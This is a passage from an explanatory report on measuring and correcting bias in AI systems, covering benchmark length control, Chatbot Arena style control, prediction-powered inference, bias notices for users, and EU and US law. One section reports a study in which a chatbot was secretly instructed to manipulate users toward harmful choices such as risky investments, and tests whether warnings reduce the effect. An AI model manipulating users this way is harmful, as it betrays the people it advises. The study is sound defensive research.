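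Developers can exploit a correction. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only good ones of about the reference length. The regression then attributed the terrible results to shortness and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. This raised the score from 3.7% on the original benchmark to 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ, the length coefficient, reduced it to 12.2%, which is still over three times the original score.

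### Style in the Arena

Chatbot Arena shows a user answers from two unnamed models and asks which is better. It ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each model a strength β and estimates the strengths from all the votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, which first appeared as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), added a term for style:

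$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \operatorname{logistic}(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z)$$

Here *z* is the difference in style between the two answers and γ is how much voters care about it. For length, *z* is the difference between the answers' token counts (tokens are words or pieces of words) divided by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Three more terms cover headings, bold text and lists.

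Suppose model A's answers are 600 tokens long and model B's are 200, so *z* is 400/800, or 0.5. If γ is 0.8, style adds 0.4 to the sum, and A will win 60% of the time even if the models are equally strong. Without the style term, A's β would have to be higher to account for those wins. The effects of style and strength can be separated because γ is the same for every pair of models and is estimated from all the battles, including those where a usually brief model wrote more.

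Controlling for style moved GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose in the rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on difficult prompts. Length had a much larger effect than formatting.

Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added controls for emojis and tone, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate how positive each answer sounded. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell on the leaderboard, and Claude 3.7 rose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also controls for how long an answer takes to load.

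### Is length really a bias?

A longer answer can be better because of what it adds. Suppose two models answer a maths problem, and one gives only the result while the other also shows its working, which lets the user check it. If the user votes for the second answer, the regression may attribute the win to length and give the model too little credit. Li and colleagues mention that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and more accurate. Their data can't separate the two effects because nobody assigned the lengths at random.

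Tone raises the same difficulty. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to prompts like "Roast me", where users asked for insults and a harsh answer was therefore a good one.

The controlled ranking therefore estimates which model people would prefer if the styles were equal. Someone who wants a model for short factual answers may find that more useful than the raw ranking. But someone who will use the model unmodified also gets its style, so the raw votes may predict their satisfaction better. Publishing both rankings seems right, since neither is the unbiased one.

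The strength of a style effect also varies between tasks. In August 2025 LMArena put its search-model leaderboard back on the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company had noticed that style affects votes differently in search and wanted to study this first. An experiment could measure the effect directly by showing users padded and unpadded versions of the same answer. Li and colleagues said they hoped to run randomised trials.

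### Counting with a biased machine

Some people use a classifier to measure abuse across many posts rather than to judge individual ones. A researcher may want to know what share of posts on a platform are abusive, or a platform may want to report whether abuse is rising. In these cases, they can correct for a bias without knowing anything about its cause.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large set of machine labels with a small random sample that people have also labelled. Call the machine's label *f* and the human label *Y*. With *N* posts that only the machine has labelled and *n* that both have, the estimate is

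$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big)$$

The first part is the average machine label. The second is the average human-minus-machine difference in the sample.

Suppose a classifier labels 30% of 10,000 posts as abusive. Human reviewers check a separate random sample of 500 posts. The classifier labels 32% of the sample as abusive, and the reviewers label 26%. The classifier's figure is 6 points higher than theirs, so the corrected figure for the 10,000 posts is 30 − 6, or 24%.

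The estimate is two points lower than the people's own figure because the classifier flagged 32% of the sample but only 30% of the larger set. This difference suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly more abuse than usual.

The margin of error depends on how often the people and the classifier disagree. Suppose that in the sample the classifier wrongly flagged 40 posts and missed 10. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval then gives:

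| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Machine labels only | 30% | ±0.9 points |
| Human labels only | 26% | ±3.8 points |
| Both combined | 24% | ±2.9 points |

The machine labels alone give a very precise but wrong answer. Combining them with 500 posts checked by people is about as good as having people check 900 posts.

With a worse classifier, the advantage disappears. If it had wrongly flagged 90 of the 500 posts and missed 60, the average difference would still be −6 points and the estimate would still be unbiased, but the margin would be ±4.9, wider than with human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by using the data to choose how much weight to give the classifier's labels, and reports that the result is essentially never worse than using the human labels alone.

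Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on several scientific questions. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human labels with the machine's help and 449 without it. To show that the Amazon had lost forest, they needed 21 labels instead of 35. The saving was proportionally smaller in a study of health insurance, which needed 5,569 instead of 6,653. In every case, an interval that treated the machine's predictions as true missed the right answer. As they acknowledge, the idea is older than machine learning, and survey statisticians have long used a version called the difference estimator.

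### Choosing which posts to check

The two main assumptions of prediction-powered inference are that the checked posts come from the same population as the rest and that the classifier did not learn from the data used for the estimate. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor predictions only make the estimate less precise, but breaking the second assumption can make it invalid. A classifier trained on the 500 checked posts would look too accurate on them, so the correction would be too small.

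Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a similar method called design-based supervised learning. It lets the researcher check some posts more often than others, provided every post has a known chance of selection above zero. Each post then gets a corrected value:

$$\tilde{Y}_i = g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - g_i)$$

*g* is a prediction of the human label, π is the chance that people check the post, and *R* is 1 if they did and 0 if they didn't. To keep the predictions independent, the researcher splits the data into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others.

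If people check 5% of posts, each discrepancy they find is multiplied by 20, because each checked post also represents 19 similar posts that nobody checked. Researchers can use the corrected values in place of labels in an average or a regression, for instance to study whether abuse varies with the poster's age.

Even a fairly accurate classifier can need correction. In one of Egami and colleagues' simulations, labels were 90% accurate, yet a 95% confidence interval from a regression on them contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also used a language model to estimate how common features such as toxicity and misinformation were in 17 collections of text. On a toxicity dataset where the model was 56.6% accurate, its estimate was off by about 35 percentage points. Correcting the estimate with 100 expert labels removed almost all the bias. But the typical error was still 4.9 points,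 barely below the 5.0 from using those 100 labels alone, because such a poor classifier adds little information. On a misinformation dataset where the model was 77.6% accurate, the typical error was 4.3 points with the corrected estimate and 5.0 with the expert labels alone.

### The wage gap in Stockholm

Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026), in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, tested the correction on a question with a known answer. They had the incomes, names and sex of 3,271 people who paid tax in Stockholm in 1920. They set aside the recorded sex and used a simple classifier to guess it from first names.

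The classifier was right 81% of the time. When it labelled someone a woman it was nearly always correct, but it took about a third of the women for men. These women's lower incomes pulled down the average for "men", so the gap looked smaller than it was:

| Source of each person's sex | Gap in log income | Women's typical income as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|
| True records | −0.822 | 44% |
| Classifier | −0.713 | 49% |
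| Classifier, corrected with 326 true records | −0.814 | 44% |

The corrected figure came within 0.01 of the truth partly by luck, since its 95% interval runs from −0.909 to −0.719. That interval still excludes the uncorrected figure and is 36% narrower than the interval from the 326 records alone.

Johansen and colleagues stress that the checked records must be a random sample with known selection probabilities. A convenience sample invalidates the correction. For example, a platform that checked only the posts users had reported would learn how the classifier performs on reported posts, which may be quite different from the rest.

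They also explain that the correction can't be used without true labels for a sample of the data. If a machine is doing something a person could do, such as reading an occupation from a census form, experts can label the sample. If it is filling in missing information, experts can label the sample only where some source records the true value. If it is measuring something no person can judge directly, there are no true labels, so researchers have to rely on indirect checks, such as whether the measure agrees with related ones.

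### A correct total and 1,000 wrong decisions

In the example of the 10,000 posts, the classifier flagged 3,000. The checked sample suggests that it wrongly flagged about 800 harmless posts (8% of all posts) and missed about 200 abusive ones (2%), so the corrected total is 3,000 − 800 + 200 = 2,400. But the correction doesn't identify which 800 posts were harmless, so if the platform has deleted everything the classifier flagged, it does nothing for the people who wrote those harmless posts.

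Design-based supervised learning produces corrected values that are useful in an average but meaningless as verdicts on individual posts. For example, if people check 5% of posts and find that one flagged post is harmless, its corrected value is 1 + 20 × (0 − 1), or −19. Egami and colleagues list individual classification among the uses their method is not meant for.

Any bias in the human labels also biases the corrected estimate. Suppose that 10 of the 130 posts that people called abusive were friendly remarks in African American English. With accurate labels, the human figure would have been 24% instead of 26%, and the corrected total 22% instead of 24%. The confidence interval doesn't account for this two-point error, and checking more posts would narrow the interval without removing the error. Estimating each annotator's error rates might help if the annotators disagreed, but not if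 they all made the same mistake.

### What the user has to know

The methods differ most in how much someone must know about the bias beforehand:

| Method | What the user needs | What it corrects | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-only model | A good description of the shortcut, and some examples where it fails | A model's individual predictions | Shortcuts nobody suspected |
| Length or style control | A bias that can be measured as a number, and many comparisons | Scores and rankings | Any mixture of style and real quality |
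| Prediction-powered inference or design-based supervised learning | A random sample with trustworthy human labels | Totals, averages and regression results | Wrong decisions about individuals, and bias in the human labels |

A platform may need more than one of these methods. The random check works without a theory of what is wrong with the classifier, and it can help the platform find one. If the platform calculates the human-minus-machine difference for each dialect, a large difference in one dialect suggests that the classifier is using a shortcut, which a bias-only model could then describe.

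The sample must be big enough for this. If 5% of posts are in African American English, a random sample of 500 will include about 25 of them, and at the rate of disagreement in the example, the margin of error for that group would be around 12 points. Checking 300 posts in the dialect would reduce it to less than 4 points. Design-based supervised learning allows this oversampling, as long as the platform records each post's chance of selection.

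## What happens when users are shown the bias and left to adjust it?

In most of the methods described so far, a developer or researcher decides what counts as bias and what to do about it. Demartini, Roitero and Mizzaro (2021) object in *Managing Bias in Human-Annotated Data* that a bias can usually be corrected in several ways, so a designer who picks one imposes a personal view, and users may never learn that anyone changed the results. They propose bias management instead, which means telling users about the bias and letting them decide whether to adjust for it.

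### A notice above the nurses

Their main example is an image search for "nurse" that returns mostly pictures of women. A designer who considered this a fault could make the search engine show men and women equally often. But most nurses are women, and someone researching the profession might then conclude that half of them are men. Bias management would handle the search in five steps:

1. Identify the bias. Find out where the pictures came from and who labelled them.
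2. Measure it. In the example, 870 of the top 1,000 results show women and 130 show men.
3. Index it. Store what is known about each picture, such as who labelled it, along with the possible adjustments, so that the search engine can retrieve them quickly.
4. Surface it. Show the user a notice with the numbers. In their 2023 version of the proposal, Demartini and colleagues added a comparison with official figures, under which women made up 89% of the country's nurses in 2016.
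5. Adapt to it. Ask whether the user wants to keep these results, which are representative of the profession, or see a balanced list.

Without the comparison in the fourth step, a user can't tell whether the results exaggerate the imbalance among nurses or, as here, slightly understate it.

Designers still choose what to count (gender, but not age or race), which population to compare it with, and which results people see first. The count itself may also be wrong. Suppose software judges gender from the pictures and misclassifies 5% of the women and 5% of the men. The notice would then report 833 women and 167 men, overstating the number of men by more than a quarter. Few people look at all 1,000 pictures, so if all the men were near the bottom of the list, the notice would describe the full list accurately but not the part the user had seen.

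Demartini and colleagues argue that no single correction suits everyone, citing a study in which groups of analysts used the same football data but disagreed about whether referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. That disagreement is a good reason for designers to disclose their choices, but it doesn't show that users would choose better.

### A recommender with a large majority

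Their other example is a system that recommends products such as films. Group A makes up 90% of its users and group B 10%, and films that one group likes generally don't appeal to the other. The system can't tell who belongs to which group, perhaps for privacy reasons. If its developers train it to maximise engagement, it will mostly recommend films that group A likes.

Demartini and colleagues warn that forcing an equal mix would disappoint most users. The table shows why, on the simplifying assumption that people like every film meant for their own group and no others:

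| Share of recommendations meant for A | Liked by users in A | Liked by users in B | Liked by users overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

They suggest either explaining to users why they got a recommendation or having the designers look for a compromise between fairness and effectiveness. Neither is very satisfying, because an explanation doesn't help anyone in group B find a film they would enjoy, and a compromise gives the decision back to the designers. A simple setting that let people tell the system what kind of film they wanted would do better. Both groups could get suitable recommendations, and nobody would have to guess who was in which group.

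### What people say they want

The 2021 paper left building and evaluating such a system to future work, and the 2023 version doesn't report testing the nurse notice. The closest evidence comes from research on news and chatbots.

In *Towards improving user awareness of search engine biases* (2023), Paramita, Kasinidou and colleagues asked 18 students in Israel, Italy and Cyprus to sketch a news search engine that would make people aware of bias. The researchers turned the sketches into eight mock-ups. Four showed the bias, for instance with a green-to-red meter beside each article. The other four changed the order of the results, either automatically or through filters and sliders that the user controlled.

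Another 132 people, mostly computer science students, then compared the two approaches. Some worked in groups, so they gave 85 responses. Of these, 35 favoured both approaches, 27 showing the bias and 22 reordering the results. The least popular designs hid biased articles or reordered results without asking, which fits Demartini and colleagues' view that people want control.

The participants also saw risks. In 14 responses they worried that the bias labels would themselves be biased, and in 13 they worried that people would use the filters to avoid views they disliked. The participants had just attended a lecture on the subject and were judging mock-ups that didn't measure any bias, so their opinions are weak evidence of what ordinary users would do.

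The same group also built a working system, which Paramita, Kasinidou and colleagues (2022) describe in *BASE*. It comes close to carrying out all five steps of bias management for news about COVID-19. It looks up each publisher's political leaning in an existing database, works out which country an article is about, and stores both in an index. Charts beside the search results show the overall mix, and clicking a bar such as "left-center" brings up only those articles.

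Twenty-one people gave the system an average usability score of 64.3 out of 100, and some found it too complicated. In a separate evaluation, 60 master's students rated the features for usefulness. Reordering the results scored 4.08 out of 5, the charts 4.02, and the icons on individual articles 3.75. Most of these students were from China. User feedback included the point that "left" and "right" don't mean the same thing in every country, so an accurate notice can still mean little to the person reading it.

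### What people read and notice

In *Navigating the Thin Line*, Cau and Tintarev (2024) measured how 257 people with strong opinions on atheism, intellectual property or school uniforms behaved when looking for information with a purpose-built search engine. Everyone assigned to a topic got the same 40 results. Some people saw them in a fairly balanced order, and others in an order that favoured the side they disagreed with. About half of the participants also saw each result labelled as for, against or neutral.

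The researchers scored the variety of viewpoints that each person clicked on, with 0 meaning no variety. The average was 0.47 with the balanced order and 0.28 with the slanted one, a clear difference. It was 0.43 with labels and 0.32 without, but this difference did not meet the strict statistical threshold the researchers had set in advance to account for running eight tests. The evidence for an effect was therefore stronger for the order of the results, which participants could not choose, than for the labels.

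When Cau and Tintarev excluded the 49 people who clicked on nothing, the labels did have a significant effect. This is weaker evidence, because they made the comparison after seeing the data, and excluding people based on their behavior can undo the balance that random assignment creates.

Cau and Tintarev suggest that the 49 participants gave up because of a backfire effect, in which people reject information that contradicts their beliefs. About 65% of them saw the slanted results, and some complained about the slant. But they were taking part in a short paid study with nothing at stake, so some may have just wanted to finish. Labels may work better on people with milder opinions. Cau and Tintarev cite an experiment by Epstein and colleagues in which alerts about biased search results reduced the results' influence on such people.

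Labels can also teach people to notice bias for themselves. *Enhancing media literacy* (Spinde, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which Demartini co-wrote, showed 470 people 23 sentences from the news. Some people saw the biased sentences highlighted based on experts' judgments, some saw highlights based on an AI model's, and some saw no highlights. Everyone then judged 23 new sentences without highlights. People who had seen the experts' labels did a quarter of a standard deviation better than those who had seen none. The AI labels had a slightly smaller effect, which could have been due to chance.

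A second experiment, with 846 people, compared different kinds of label. Underlining biased phrases best prepared people to find biased sentences in an unmarked article about the James Webb telescope. When phrases were marked as typical of the left or the right, 70.8% of people correctly picked the more biased of two articles, compared with 62.7% of those without the marks. But people who had seen these marks did slightly worse on the unmarked article, perhaps because the marks had made them think about politics instead of wording. Both experiments tested people within minutes, so the benefits may not last.

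### Warnings about chatbots

Knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily protect people from it. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues, some with an AI assistant that suggested slanted ways to finish their sentences. The attitudes of those who used the assistant moved towards its position. In the second experiment, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift.

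*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) similarly found that politically slanted chatbots influenced people's opinions whether or not they recognised the slant. Telling people where a statement came from may not help either. In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) told some participants that part of what they were reading was AI-generated, and this made no difference to how much they agreed with gender-biased statements.

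More specific warnings can work much better. For *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), Smith, Eslami and colleagues had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot secretly instructed to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky investments. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of them got a warning that it could be manipulative. From then on, a tag appeared under each manipulative reply, and they could click for an explanation of the tactic. Their beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for people who got no warnings.

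However, the researchers knew which replies to tag because the chatbot recorded its chosen tactic before writing each one. A real warning system would have to detect manipulation from the text alone. When the researchers tried this with a language model, its labels hardly agreed with those of two human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other. The experiment therefore shows how well a notice can work when the tactic behind each reply is already known.

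A notice can also make people distrust good information. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue for the consensus among economists and not to make up evidence. Before the conversation, some people read a general notice that AI systems may be biased. Others read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, so Democrats and Republicans got opposite notices about the same model.

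| Notice before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the misconception, on a scale of 0 to 4 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Training data favours the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, plus details of the OpenAI chief executive's links to that party | 0.86 |

The general notice had no detectable effect, while the partisan ones made ChatGPT 23% and 28% less persuasive. The researchers say the notices contained only factual information, so a company could turn either side against an accurate answer by choosing which facts to display. To be useful, a notice should describe a bias in the answer the user is reading, as the tags in Smith and colleagues' experiment did, rather than a reputation for bias, which is much less informative.

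### Most people may never touch the setting

None of these studies measured how many people would switch from representative to balanced results, but some evidence suggests that many wouldn't. An early version of Smith and colleagues' interface had a side panel with detailed evidence about the chatbot's behaviour. The 12 people who tried this version rarely used the panel, and several found it overwhelming. The researchers replaced it with a shorter optional summary and kept the compulsory first warning.

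If only 5% of people change a setting, the other 95% get whatever the designers chose. Bias management then leaves most of the power with designers, which is what Demartini and colleagues wanted to avoid. It would still be better than a hidden correction, because anyone who cared could find out about the default and change it.

The people who do nothing may also be the ones whose prejudices matter most. *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results* (2022) describes an experiment by Otterbacher and colleagues in three countries, which found that sexist people were less likely to notice and report gender bias in image search results. Demartini and colleagues cite this research as evidence that one correction can't suit everyone. It seems at least as good a reason not to rely on users to make the correction. A notice would point out the imbalance to a sexist person, but someone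 who thinks nursing is women's work has no reason to click on "balanced".

### The people harmed are often someone else

Demartini and colleagues mention job applications as a task where users may benefit from fairness, but the user of recruitment software is the employer. Suppose the software ranks 100 equally qualified applicants, half of them women, and puts nine men and one woman in the top ten. A recruiter who saw a notice about this could ask for a balanced list or ignore the problem. The women ranked lower would not see the notice and could not adjust the ranking.

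People whose friendly remarks the comment classifier wrongly flags are in the same position. The same was true of patients at the hospital Obermeyer and colleagues studied, who could not choose a different risk score.

Demartini and colleagues consider it an advantage that their approach takes responsibility away from developers, who might otherwise impose their own perspective. This is a serious weakness when a decision affects a third party, because the user makes the choice but doesn't suffer if it's a bad one. In these cases, the developer or employer should correct a harmful bias rather than make the correction optional. Showing the bias to a recruiter or moderator may still help them catch mistakes.

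### Notices that upset people

Demartini and colleagues themselves worry that notices could do harm. Some people may be uncomfortable with evidence of discrimination and feel safer with results that match their own culture, even if those results reinforce stereotypes. The right adjustment may also vary by country. For example, women are the majority in science and engineering at many Indian and Iranian universities, so a notice based on American figures would mislead people there.

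Their solution is again to let each person decide. This is reasonable for someone who finds the notices distressing, but it also lets people choose to see stereotypes without comment, which could affect how they treat others. None of the studies above measured this kind of harm.

### Where the choice does belong to the user

User choice is most suitable when the user bears the consequences and knows something the designer doesn't, such as the purpose of a search. A student writing about the nursing profession needs representative pictures, while someone designing a poster to recruit more men may want a balanced set. Both type the same word into the search engine, so the designer can't know which results to show.

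Film recommendations are similar, since a person who picks the wrong setting only wastes an evening. A social media user could also reasonably decide how many comments with swearing to filter out of their own feed. Those comments would still be available to everyone else, whereas a platform that deletes them decides for all its users and for the people who wrote them.

The system must also have enough material to offer a real alternative. With only 130 men in the top 1,000 results, a balanced list would run out after 260 pictures. To find more men, the search engine would have to look further down its rankings, where the pictures may be less relevant.

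## Do laws and standards ask for bias to be removed or managed?

Few legal texts require models to be free of bias. Most of the newer ones require developers to check for bias and keep records, and leave discriminatory results to older laws. Discrimination law protects job applicants, so an employer who buys recruitment software can't leave fairness to a setting that recruiters control.

### "Harmful bias managed"

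The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance on AI for companies. Its most detailed publication on bias, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), states that nobody can achieve "zero risk of bias". It gives two main reasons for choosing a different goal. First, bias comes from institutions and human judgment as well as from data, so balancing a dataset deals with only part of it. Second, some bias is deliberate and useful, as when an online shop favours products a customer is likely to want.

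NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (*AI RMF 1.0*, January 2023) lists "fair – with harmful bias managed" among the qualities of a trustworthy system. It states that reducing harmful bias doesn't necessarily make a system fair. For example, predictions might be balanced across groups while people with disabilities can't use the system. Under the framework, organisations assign responsibility, identify who could be harmed, measure the risks and act on them, which may mean not building the system. Each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk, so a company could follow every step and still accept a good deal of bias.

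NIST is revising the framework. In a July 2025 plan, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The obvious target is a section on workforce diversity, but the wording about harmful bias could stay. In July 2026, NIST released draft templates for public documentation of AI systems, with comments due by 16 September.

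### What the EU requires of high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding. Article 10 covers "high-risk" systems that learn from data, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Developers of these systems must examine their data for biases likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases.

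"Mitigate" is weaker than "remove", and the Act's other requirements are also qualified. The data must be sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. Article 15 comes closest to demanding elimination. It requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs are used in the next round of training.

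Article 10 of the EU AI Act partly settles which population a dataset should match. The dataset's statistical properties have to suit the people and the place the system is for, so a developer can't defend a hiring tool for Portugal by showing that its data matches Germany's population. But the article doesn't name a fairness metric, so the developer still has to choose between equal error rates and equally reliable scores when base rates differ.

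Nobody has to comply with Article 10 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules a few days before most of them were due to apply:

| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
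| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose developers and users must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore use a hiring tool first sold in November 2027 for years without Article 10 applying to it.

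### Permission to collect sensitive data

A developer usually needs to know some applicants' ethnicity to find out whether a hiring tool is worse for one ethnic group. EU data protection law generally forbids companies to process ethnicity and other "special categories" of data, such as religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so testing for sex bias is legally easier.

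The AI Act originally made an exception for developers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the developers and users of other AI systems and models. The European Commission had also wanted to relax the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". Legislators restored the stricter wording, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

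Anyone relying on the exception must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect people's privacy, for instance by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
- No other party gets access.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that is sooner.
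- Its records explain why it needed the data.

These protections are sensible, but some will make it harder to check for bias. The fourth seems to make it difficult to give the data to an outside auditor. Under the fifth, a developer who fixes a bias may have to collect the data again to check later whether it has come back.

The comment classifier isn't a high-risk system, so Article 10 won't apply to it. A platform could now rely on Article 4a to test whether the classifier flags too many harmless comments by Black users, if it can show that the test is strictly necessary and that the bias is likely to harm their rights. But it doesn't have to run the test, because the article expressly creates no duty to look for bias in systems that aren't high-risk.

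### Disclosing what a model learned from

The AI Act has a separate rule for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since August 2025, developers releasing a new one have had to publish a summary of its training content, using an official template. Developers of older models have until August 2027. They must list the main datasets and the most heavily used websites. The summary could show that a model was trained mostly on English-language sites, but it includes little about how people labelled the data. Copyright holders are among the main intended readers.

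California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to generative AI publicly available to Californians. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) explains that developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets covering twelve topics, including the sources, the types of label, whether the data contains personal information, and how the developer cleaned it. Bias isn't one of the twelve, so a developer could describe them all accurately without mentioning that the annotators had marked every slur as abusive.

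Elon Musk's company xAI, which came joint last in the 2025 transparency index, sued to block the law. It argues that its training data is a trade secret and that forced disclosure violates its right to free speech. Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed. In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), CAIDP expected the appeal court's opinion before the end of the year and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply.

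### Unequal treatment and unequal effects

Whether a biased result is lawful depends mainly on discrimination law, not on disclosure rules. In US law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, and disparate impact means that a rule that looks neutral disproportionately harms one group. The nearest EU terms are direct and indirect discrimination.

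Suppose hiring software rejects everyone with a career gap of more than a year. It passes 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, mostly because more of the women have taken time off to look after children. The software applies the same rule to men and women, so this isn't disparate treatment. But women pass at two-thirds of the men's rate, below the four-fifths that US agencies adopted as a rule of thumb in 1978.

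A gap in selection rates between groups doesn't by itself make hiring software unlawful. Under US employment law, the employer can defend the rule that produces the gap by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. A rejected applicant can still win by pointing to a less harmful alternative that would have served the employer as well. EU law similarly requires the rule to be an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Both systems start from something like demographic parity but allow departures from it for a good enough reason. This standard is more flexible than any of the fairness metrics and harder to turn into code.

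### The legal risk in correcting by group

An employer who notices the gap can't simply pass another 20 women, because the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If Ann and Bea, the college applicants with admissions test scores of 62 and 55, had been applying for a job, adding ten points to Bea's score because of her race would have been illegal, even if there was evidence that the test understated her group's ability. That evidence could, however, have been a reason to replace the test.

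Throwing out test results because of a racial disparity can also be illegal. New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. In 2023 the court struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

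EU law leaves somewhat more room for what it calls positive action. In 1995 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule in the German city-state of Bremen that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. Two years later it accepted a similar rule that allowed a man to be chosen if his individual circumstances favored him. An algorithm that always adds the same bonus for women looks more like the Bremen rule.

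The risk of a correction depends largely on how close group membership comes to the decision about an individual. The last column is a rough reading of US employment law:

| Correction | Where it uses group membership | Legal risk in US hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a better target, as in the health program | Only in testing the result | Low |
| Collecting more records from a group with too few | In gathering data | Low |
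| Editing a model so that it ignores race and sex | In designing the edit, which is the same for everyone | Probably low |
| Reweighing the training records | In training, though the finished model need not know anyone's group | Unsettled |
| Adding points or using separate cutoffs | In each decision | Unlawful for employment tests |

The law often allows the methods that worked best in the experiments on removal, which are those in the first and third rows. The law is less helpful in cases like Baumann's simulated college, where a classifier had to use each applicant's group to be fair.

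### Federal retreat and Colorado's second attempt

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies, in *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. An executive order can't repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so rejected applicants can still sue. In May 2025, for instance, a federal judge let older job-seekers bring a collective claim that Workday's screening software had a disparate impact on them.

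Agencies have also been withdrawing guidance. *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (Klein, 2026) reported on 3 December that the Education Department had dropped more than 100 documents, including one on AI bias. Together these changes give a cautious US company a reason to leave a disparity uncorrected, because correcting it by group may count as disparate treatment, while the government is less likely to pursue the disparity itself.

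Colorado tried to go further than federal law with a 2024 AI act that would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The act never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both bills, told CBS News (2026) that he was perhaps "a little bit ahead" of his time with the first.

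Colorado's new AI law, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although a lawsuit by xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Under the law, a company that sells software for decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters must tell its customers the kinds of data it used and the software's known limitations. An employer that uses the software must notify applicants and give those it rejects an explanation within 30 days. Rejected applicants can also ask for a review by a trained person who doesn't simply defer to the software.

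That review gives the person harmed some power, but the employer has to offer it only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and only the state's attorney general can enforce these rules. The law also excludes content moderation, so it doesn't help someone whose friendly comment a platform has deleted.

### Neutral models for the US government

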